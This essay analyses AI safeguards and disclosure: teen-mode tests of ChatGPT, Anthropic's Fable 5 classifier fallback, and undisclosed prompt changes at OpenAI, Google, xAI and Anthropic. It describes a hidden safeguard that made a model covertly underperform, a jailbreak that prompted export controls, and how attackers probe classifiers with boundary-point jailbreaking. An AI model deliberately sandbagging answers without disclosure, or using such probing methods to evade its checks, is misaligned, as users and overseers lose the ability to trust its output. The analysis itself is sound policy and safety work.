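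OpenAI included the under-18 rules in GPT-6 Astra's main post-training. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods, the two weakest areas in August. OpenAI has since published under-18 results for other models in the family, most recently GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. The tests use some of the hardest examples from real conversations, and OpenAI warns against using the scores to estimate how often failures occur in normal use. The scores also apply only when the protections are on, so they don't cover teenagers whom the age estimate misses.

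### Common Sense Media's tests

On October 7, 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent between July 13 and August 17 and the rest between August 25 and September 28. Testers used ordinary accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and repeated the prompts after the launch.

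The most detailed comparison used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the responses to those 201 prompts changed as follows:

| The response included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
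| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance and was concentrated in a few subjects. The share of responses with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which needed them.

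It isn't clear that the teen mode caused these changes. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on August 6, during the first round of tests, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, during the second. The Institute acknowledges that it can't separate the mode's effect from a new model's, the same problem as with Bing's styles. Its results are better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved in September than of what the teen mode changed.

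The rating depends mainly on a threshold. For each of five severe harms, the Institute requires a crisis resource in at least 95% of the responses that call for one, and ChatGPT fell short on three. ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused all the romantic and sexual roleplay that testers requested. The threshold helps explain how the Institute could fail a product that does so well in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI scores whether a response breaks its rules, so a kind and accurate reply that omits the hotline can pass. The Institute would count the same reply as a miss if it named no other resource.

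The testers also tried to trigger the alerts to parents. They linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. They received no alerts in these tests and four in the longer tests, which ran for weeks. The Institute concluded that an alert depends more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

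OpenAI replied that a parent and teen have to link their accounts about three hours before alerts can work, and added this to its help page. The Institute checked its records, found that some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others had not, and stood by its conclusion. The delay weakens the experiment but doesn't explain all the missing alerts, since the older links should have worked. The accounts that did produce alerts had both a long history and a long-standing link, so the tests can't show which of the two mattered. Under either explanation, a parent who links an account during a crisis may get no alert that evening.

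To test the age estimate, the Institute registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and had testers write as young teenagers. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats on middle school, puberty and summer camp, sometimes saying outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but this evidently had no effect on the component that sets the mode, and no account moved to the teen mode. A week may be too short for an estimate based partly on habits. But a parent who saw ChatGPT mention the child's age could easily assume that the protections were on.

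TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems make mistakes. Before the tests, the Youth AI Safety Institute complained in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had not disclosed how well it detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. Testing a few accounts for seven days can prove that the age estimate sometimes fails, but can't measure how often.

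When a parent schedules study hours, the software turns on study mode by adding "@study" to the start of each of the teen's prompts. The teen can see and delete this text, and after testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI's help page accurately describes study hours as a default for new chats, but parents may expect a setting that teens can't turn off.

### How Fable 5's fallback works

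When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used classifiers to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). It deliberately flagged most biology and chemistry requests, harmless or not, so that it could release the model sooner. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered the flagged requests, and Anthropic told users each time this happened. Another safeguard at launch was not visible to users.

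In Anthropic's apps, the fallback is automatic. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that Fable 5 can also be set to refuse flagged requests. This option matters mostly to developers who use the API. A person chatting will usually prefer a slightly weaker answer to none, but a program that depends on Fable 5's abilities may handle a clear refusal better than a weaker answer given without notice. Two products built on the same model can therefore respond differently to the same flagged request.

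The fallback limits how much a flagged request can help an attacker. Let $h_s$ be the help that the stronger model would give with a dangerous task and $h_w$ the help that the weaker one would give. If the classifier misses a share $m$ of such requests, the average help is

$$m h_s + (1-m)h_w = h_w + m(h_s - h_w)$$

Suppose that $h_s$ is 100, $h_w$ is 40 and the classifier misses 5%. The attacker gets 43 on average. If flagged requests were refused, the attacker would get only 5 from Fable 5, but could take the refused requests to Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, and still get 43 in total. Either way, the release of Fable 5 adds only 3 to the 40 available from Opus 4.8 alone. With switching, a harmless user whom the classifier flags still gets a good answer, and loses only the amount by which Fable 5's answer would have been better.

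The calculation treats every request as separate. In a long task, Fable 5 may do much of the work before a classifier flags anything (27 turns on average in the exploit-writing test), and the weaker model then continues from there.

Opus 4.8 completed 57% of the mostly simple hacking tasks that Anthropic's automated attacker set it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is too strong a claim for hacking in general. Anthropic claims only that the weaker model provides less help. Users can also get more help whenever Anthropic improves the fallback model, and by August biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5. For hacking, Opus 5 has its own classifiers and falls back to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says these classifiers trigger the fallback less often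 than Fable 5's do.

### Under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests is lower. If each session had 20 requests and the classifier flagged them independently, a 5% rate per session would correspond to

$$1 - 0.95^{1/20} \approx 0.26\%$$

of requests. For a regular user, though, the fallbacks add up. Someone with ten sessions a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one fallback in a week.

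These calculations assume that fallbacks are spread evenly, which they certainly weren't. A biology teacher could hit one in nearly every session and a novelist none, and the average would still be below 5%. Anthropic published the figure on the day of release, so the data must have come from earlier users, whose questions may have differed from the public's.

### Withdrawal and return

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, as the only way to be sure of blocking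 every foreign national.

Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak mattered. When it repeated the work in Amazon's report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic had an interest in finding that the jailbreak mattered little, and Amazon is one of its partners and investors. Still, comparing models is the right way to test whether the jailbreak gave anyone a new ability. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

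On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but Anthropic knew who would use it, whereas Fable 5 was for anyone with an account. The same day, OpenAI announced that at the government's request only approved customers, about 20 at first, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. By August, that model was available to ChatGPT's paying subscribers.

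The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier trained to block the reported technique, a single narrow jailbreak. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. The classifier also made the product worse for many programmers who had never tried to misuse it. Poireault reports that Anthropic admitted the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

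### Complaints and fewer fallbacks

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, with basic biology questions blocked and programming tasks more restricted. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes reports of sessions that stopped mid-task and quotes a joke that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Complaints like these are good evidence that a kind of error occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because people rarely post about questions that a model answered normally.

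Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on August 7. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, with comments from experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks to the weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85%. Health questions, school biology and much clinical work now usually stay with Fable 5. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers therefore can't yet use Fable 5 for their work.

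The 85% figure counts fallbacks, and some of those eliminated may have been correct. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't say how often. The improvement is probably real, though. At launch Anthropic had blocked nearly all of biology, and most biology questions are harmless, so the new classifier could remove many false positives without missing anything dangerous.

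Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, presumably the same reduction as in August, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The cybersecurity reduction may partly reflect a rule change rather than fewer false positives, because Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, which it did not allow Fable 5 to do. A programmer who asks for such a search may no longer get a fallback, even if the classifier is no more accurate than before.

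Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when customers use several models, but his account fits the complaints. It also suggests that false positives cost Anthropic business, so Anthropic has both commercial and scientific reasons to reduce them.

### Access for verified professionals

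An operator can't tell the sender's intent from the text of a dual-use request, so access programmes also use information about who is asking. In the pipeline's notation, the mode becomes $c(x, u)$, where $u$ is what the operator knows about the user.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to the partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software. It also planned to give a small number of life scientists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. Lifting safeguards separately makes sense, because a biologist's credentials are no reason to allow help with hacking. Anthropic has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The program loosens the public biology safeguards for participants but does not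 remove them entirely.

Verifying users makes a classifier less useful if it leaves fewer harmful requests to catch. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful requests per 1,000,000, 1.9% of the classifier's flags were right. Suppose that vetting reduces the harmful requests to 1 in 1,000,000. The same classifier still flags about 5,000 harmless requests to catch that one, so only about 0.02% of its flags are right. Loosening the classifier for vetted users therefore avoids flagging thousands of harmless requests for each harmful one it lets through. But that harmful request may come from a stolen account or a malicious insider with real expertise, and it reaches a model with fewer safeguards.

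Such programmes also shut out people who can't easily prove what they do, including students, independent researchers and scientists at small institutions abroad. Their harmless questions still go to the weaker model. Anthropic has kept this division in later releases, with Fable 5.2 as the public model and Mythos 5.2 as the restricted one.

### Reading a fallback rate

Suppose that an operator publishes the share $F$ of requests that its classifier flags. If a share $\pi$ of all requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

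$$F = \pi t + (1-\pi) f$$

If one request in 10,000 is harmful and $F$ is 5%, then $f$ is 4.99% when the classifier catches every harmful request ($t = 1$) and 5.00% when it catches none ($t = 0$). The published rate is therefore almost a direct measure of how many harmless people the safeguards affect, but it is practically useless for finding out whether they stop anyone dangerous.

Counting the misses requires searching the requests that the classifier let through. In the earlier example, 5 harmful requests per 1,000,000 got past, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 unflagged requests to find one, which makes automated searches more practical. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It can then catch things that the live classifier missed, but a count of them would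 still omit anything the later search also missed.

Fallback rates can also fall because users give up. Imagine 1,000 users with 100 sessions each. Fifty are biologists who get a fallback in 60% of their sessions, and the other 950 get one in 1%. The overall rate is 3.95%. If 40 of the biologists leave for another company's model, the rate drops to 1.6%, a cut of almost 60% with no change to the classifier. The rate also falls if the biologists stay but stop asking Claude about biology. Anthropic's 85% figure avoids this problem if the company ran the old and new classifiers on the same requests, but not if it compared sessions before and after an update.

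All the error figures for Fable 5's fallback come from Anthropic, but the fallback notices make part of an independent check easy. An outside group could write a few thousand harmless biology and programming questions, send them from ordinary accounts and count how often the notice appears, much as the Youth AI Safety Institute counted alerts and hotlines. It could ask the same questions again after each update, so departing users would not distort the result. Measuring how many dangerous requests the system misses would be much harder for outsiders, because they would have to send such requests, get Anthropic's permission to keep their accounts and find experts to judge the answers.

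## Case reports of prompts changed without the user's knowledge

Outsiders can count Fable 5's fallbacks because Anthropic announces each one. When a company changes a prompt without notice, outsiders usually find out only if the company mentions the practice or the answers look odd enough that people investigate. A company can also disclose that it changes some prompts but not tell users when it has changed theirs, which was the main complaint about Fable 5.

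### DALL-E 3

In October 2023, OpenAI added the image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. ChatGPT rewrote each request as a longer description before passing it to the generator. According to OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3, the rewriting also removed the names of public figures, made branded objects generic and gave people specific attributes. OpenAI added the attributes partly to reduce bias, because DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, young and female when a prompt didn't specify.

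OpenAI described all this in the card, and ChatGPT users could click on a finished picture to read the prompt behind it. The company had disclosed less about DALL-E 2. In July 2022, it announced a technique for making that model's pictures of people more diverse, but didn't explain how the technique worked. When users asked for a person holding a sign without specifying the sign's text, some of the signs read "black" or "female", words that OpenAI's software had evidently added to the end of the prompt.

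OpenAI acknowledges in its card for DALL-E 3 that rewriting can alter what a request means. Early versions of the rewriting added too much detail and sometimes gave human features to things that weren't people. When OpenAI opened DALL-E 3 to developers in November 2023, it returned the rewritten prompt with every picture, in a field called "revised_prompt". Developers couldn't switch the rewriting off, but they could compare the rewritten prompt with their own. This disclosure was very complete, and it took OpenAI almost no extra work because the text already existed.

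### Gemini's images of people

It is less clear what Google changed in its Gemini chatbot. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, wrote on February 23, 2024 that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. "Tuned" could mean that software added words to the prompt, that Google had retrained a model, or both. Some users got Gemini to display what it presented as its rewritten prompts, with ethnic terms added. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can generate a plausible but false account of how it works.

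Google did not tell users that its tuning, as well as their own words, helped determine who appeared in a picture. They found out when Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 and America's founders as people of various ethnicities. Raghavan explained that the tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range of people. He said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

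Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people on February 22 and began restoring it in late August, with a newer image model and at first only for paying customers. The fault was probably in the classifier $c$ as much as in the transformation $T$. Varying the people shown is a reasonable default for "a doctor", but the system needed to recognise requests where that default shouldn't apply.

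### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. By xAI's account, somebody changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, adding an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the usual review, but did not name the person. Users noticed within hours, because Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI then published Grok's system prompts, promised to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

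xAI said the July incident was an accident. On the night of July 7, an update to the code that feeds Grok on X restored some old instructions, including instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Users couldn't see these instructions. During the 16 hours the update was active, Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the results, deleted the old code, and apologised on July 12.

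xAI had been publishing its prompts for almost two months by then. Since the old lines came in through other code, a reader of the published file would presumably not have known that they were active. Both explanations are also xAI's own, and outsiders have no way to check who made the May change or whether the July one was accidental.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its system card described a restriction on requests about frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's original wording, according to which the software would make Fable 5 less effective on such requests through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Only prompt modification changes the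 text of the prompt. Steering vectors change the model's activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which software can switch on for selected requests. The passage doesn't specify which method Anthropic used or what a modified prompt contained.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, at least 30% of their requests would have been affected, or at least 3% if they sent ten times the average. Anthropic also promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", according to the longer quotation by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The passage thus describes a model that would try to help but do less well, and it does not mention deliberate errors.

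Users could learn of the policy from the 319-page system card, but they could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Anthropic's launch post described only the classifiers that send requests to Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users whenever this happened. That was true, but anyone who read only the post would have concluded that all the new restrictions were visible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the omission "quite misleading", which seems fair.

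Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that people who use AI to study cancer also do AI research. None of these critics identified a particular answer that the safeguard had weakened, but Anthropic had designed it so that users couldn't tell.

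Anthropic announced the reversal on June 10. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". On June 11 it replaced the original description in the system card and noted the change in a changelog. The hidden version had been public for about two days.

The reversal addressed only part of the complaint, because Anthropic kept the restriction itself. The company explained in its card that faster AI development elsewhere could produce dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It also cited national security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, because it did not want Claude to help adversaries of the United States improve their chips. A visible notice does not address two objections to the policy.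 Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research and so would increase its lead. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who said the policy seemed to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

### Effects on the model itself

Section 7.6 of Anthropic's revised card records two concerns about the model's welfare. Anthropic doesn't claim to know whether Claude has experiences, but it monitors for signs of distress. Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, followed by apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked distress in the model's behaviour and with probes on its internal state, and found that the launched version of the safeguard caused no increase.

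The other concern was that the safeguard might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. In later interviews, Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback to the hidden version but still expressed some concerns. The section gives no figures and doesn't list the objections, so readers can't judge how serious they were. The interviews are also weak evidence of the model's preferences, because Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

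Whether or not a model can suffer, the prototypes' failures are evidence that limiting one ability inside a running model can disrupt its reasoning more generally. Falling back to a weaker model carries less of this risk because that model answers in its normal state.

### Whether hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat

In a statement to developers quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic defended its original choice of a hidden safeguard by saying that people can probe a visible one. The company said a visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target, with very few false positives, and be ready sooner.

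There is good evidence for the point about probing. The LessWrong essay cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly revises a prompt according to whether the classifier flagged it. The method has found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. It relies on feedback about whether each attempt worked, which a notice provides.

A rough calculation shows how much hiding might help. Say that a classifier misses 5% of the ways an attacker might word a type of request. With a notice on every flagged request, the attacker needs about 20 attempts to find a wording that works, and recognises it because no notice appears. Without notices, the attacker has to judge by the quality of the answers. If the full model completes 80% of such tasks and the limited one 60%, then telling which of the two is answering takes about

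$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}+1.282\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{0.8-0.6}\right)^2 \approx 41$$

graded tasks for each wording. (This allows a 5% chance of mistaking the full model for the limited one and a 10% chance of the reverse.) Testing 20 wordings then takes about 820 requests instead of 20.

Having to do forty times the work would stop a casual user, but probably not a company that trains frontier models. Such a company can generate 820 requests automatically, and much of the work in question is easy to grade because the speed of a training program can be measured. One reader commented under the LessWrong essay that Chinese developers would learn within hours to recognise a weakened answer and treat it as a refusal. Another replied that this would be hard for somebody who had never seen the unrestricted model do AI research.

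I think the reply identifies the main issue, which is that the calculation assumes the attacker knows the 80% figure. Without that baseline, the attacker can't tell whether a 60% success rate is the best the model can do. An attacker could estimate the baseline from similar tasks that the classifier doesn't flag, but a hidden safeguard would still be harder to probe than a visible one.

Anthropic's claim about false positives follows from the same reasoning. If attackers can find the edge of what a classifier flags, the developer has to block a wide margin of harmless requests around the dangerous ones, but a narrow margin may be enough if they can't. After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One reader of the LessWrong essay reported a fallback to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning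 paper, which was not an attempt to build a competitor.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large the difference was, though. The company published no comparable rate for the visible version, and 0.03% was an estimate of all the requests affected, including any the classifier flagged correctly. If one request in 10,000 was about frontier development and the classifier caught every one, two thirds of its flags would have been wrong.

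The LessWrong essay also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards against hacking and biological weapons, if hiding makes safeguards stronger. One possible answer is that false positives would be more dangerous in those areas. If a hospital's security team asked Fable 5 to search the hospital's software for flaws and got a deliberately weak search, the team might conclude that the software was safe. That reasoning would also count against hiding the restriction on AI research, because researchers rely on the model's answers too.

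### What users could no longer tell

Willison's post repeats the title of a June 9 post by Ready (2026), who trains small models for a travel start-up. Ready argued that after a bad answer he would be unable to tell whether the model was confused, his problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had taken effect. Ordinary companies now train and adapt models as part of their products, so he couldn't be sure that his own work fell outside "frontier" development.

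How much this should worry someone depends on how often the safeguard affects that person's requests. Let $r$ be the share of a user's requests that it restricts, $b_1$ the chance that a restricted answer is bad, and $b_0$ the chance that an ordinary one is. The probability that a bad answer is due to the safeguard is

$$\frac{r b_1}{r b_1 + (1-r) b_0}$$

Suppose $b_1$ is 50% and $b_0$ is 10%. If 0.03% of requests are restricted, which is the average rate, the safeguard accounts for about 0.15% of bad answers, or one in 670, and a user can reasonably ignore it. For a researcher with 5% of requests restricted, it accounts for 21%. That researcher has to seriously consider the safeguard as a possible cause of every bad answer, even though the model's own mistakes cause most of them.

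Anthropic's critics therefore had the stronger case for a small group of users and a weak one for nearly everybody else. But users didn't know which group they were in. The LessWrong essay reports that the writer's friends in safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and so hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. By hesitating, they lost the model's help on all their requests, including those the safeguard would never have affected. They might have lost less help under a visible safeguard, even one with ten times as many false positives.

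A hidden safeguard would cause a different problem in studies that measure a model's ability, because it weakens performance on the same kinds of task every time. Repeating an experiment reduces random error but not this bias, so more trials only make the wrong result look more certain. If a safeguard restricts 20 of the 100 research tasks in a test and lowers success on those from 80% to 60%, the total score falls by four points, and the researchers would slightly underestimate the model's research ability. This error would be awkward in studies of how fast AI can improve itself, since they test the abilities that the safeguard limited.

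When fallback is visible, researchers can measure the effect of safeguards and account for it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, and that safeguards caused 20.9% of its attempts to fall back to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 88%. If Anthropic's software had silently weakened the answers instead, an outside tester would have had only the 84.3% score.

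Users can't complain about a restriction they can't see. According to the essay, users' complaints helped make Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate, and a hidden safeguard could grow broader without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic can also look for false positives in the traffic it keeps for 30 days. But unlike the sender, a reviewer who reads a flagged request may not know whether it came from a competitor or a student.

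*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, also concludes that the safeguard plausibly ran contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The constitution says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is failing to, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". (Sandbagging is performing below one's ability on purpose.) Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the policy in the card, but the constitution's rule is about individual responses. Training a model to be open about its limits is less valuable if the developer then hides those limits with other software, because users deal with the whole system and can't tell which part produced an answer.

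Anthropic was probably right that a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, but it underestimated the harm to people whose requests it would never have restricted. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert had asked why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade requests about AI research. When it did so, he credited the company with a quick change but added that this didn't fully restore the trust it had broken.

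### Notices, refusal reasons and published prompts

Under Anthropic's revised arrangement, users of its apps see a notice naming the model that answered. The main API refuses flagged requests by default and returns a reason that includes a machine-readable category. Developers can retry with another model themselves or have Anthropic switch models automatically, in which case the response records the switch.

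A notice is the best remedy for someone in a chat, who can reword the question or judge the answer with more caution. Machine-readable reasons are more useful for research, because a program can count the affected requests and exclude them or run them again. They are also more useful to attackers, who can automate their probing. These reasons reach only the developer, so if an app built on Fable 5 switches to Opus 4.8 and its developer doesn't pass the message on, the app's users aren't told about the switch, just as they weren't told under the hidden safeguard.

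Published system prompts reveal instructions that apply to everybody, but not what happens to a single request. The remedies would have worked differently in each case:

| Case | Notice on each affected answer | Details returned through the API | Published system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Reveals that ChatGPT rewrote the request | Reveals the exact new text, as OpenAI chose to do | Reveals the rules for rewriting, but not the result |
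| Gemini | Reveals that something besides the request shaped the picture | Reveals any added words, but not retraining | Reveals any standing rule about variety |
| Grok, May 2025 | Of little use, since the change applied to all replies | Reveals the instruction if the API returns the full prompt | Reveals the instruction if the file matches the live prompt |
| Grok, July 2025 | Of little use, for the same reason | Reveals the old lines if the API returns the full prompt | Misses lines that other code adds |
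| Fable 5 | Reveals the restriction, as Anthropic now does | Reveals the restriction and its category | Misses a change made only to flagged requests |

None of these measures would expose an operator that wanted to deceive its users, because a notice appears only if the operator's software sends it, and the operator could publish one prompt and run another. They protect better against carelessness, which by the companies' own accounts caused the Gemini incident and the second Grok incident.

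An operator worried about probing could also delay its notices. If Anthropic waited a day to tell users that it had restricted an answer, an attacker who revises each attempt based on the last one would need about 20 days for 20 attempts, instead of a few minutes. An honest user would still learn about the restriction, though perhaps after building on the weak answer. Attackers could get around the delay by trying many wordings at once, so it would work best against methods that need many rounds, such as boundary-point jailbreaking. In its statement, Anthropic compared only immediate notices with no notices.

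### Cases nobody has found

All five cases became known either because the company described the practice in a system card, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or because the effects on the output were obvious, as with Gemini and Grok. A small change to a few requests that the company did not disclose would be much harder to detect. The known cases are therefore a biased sample that probably overrepresents blunders and fairly open companies.

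These cases prove that companies can change prompts and answers without users knowing, but they don't show how common the practice is. If companies made $N$ undisclosed changes and outsiders discovered each with probability $d$, the expected number of discoveries is $Nd$. We would expect five discoveries from 5 changes that were certain to be found, or from 500 that each had a 1% chance of being found. Nobody knows $d$, and it must be far higher for a change that makes a chatbot praise Hitler than for one that makes its advice about chip design slightly worse.

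These cases may also affect what companies disclose. One reader of the LessWrong essay commented that Anthropic could easily have left the safeguard out of the system card, since a model that is still trying to help is hard to catch. Another replied that some of Anthropic's own researchers would have objected, and that a leak would have done ten times the damage. Anthropic did disclose the safeguard, and within a day it was accused of "secret sabotage" based on its own document. Other companies could conclude that they should notify users, or that they should write less in their system cards.
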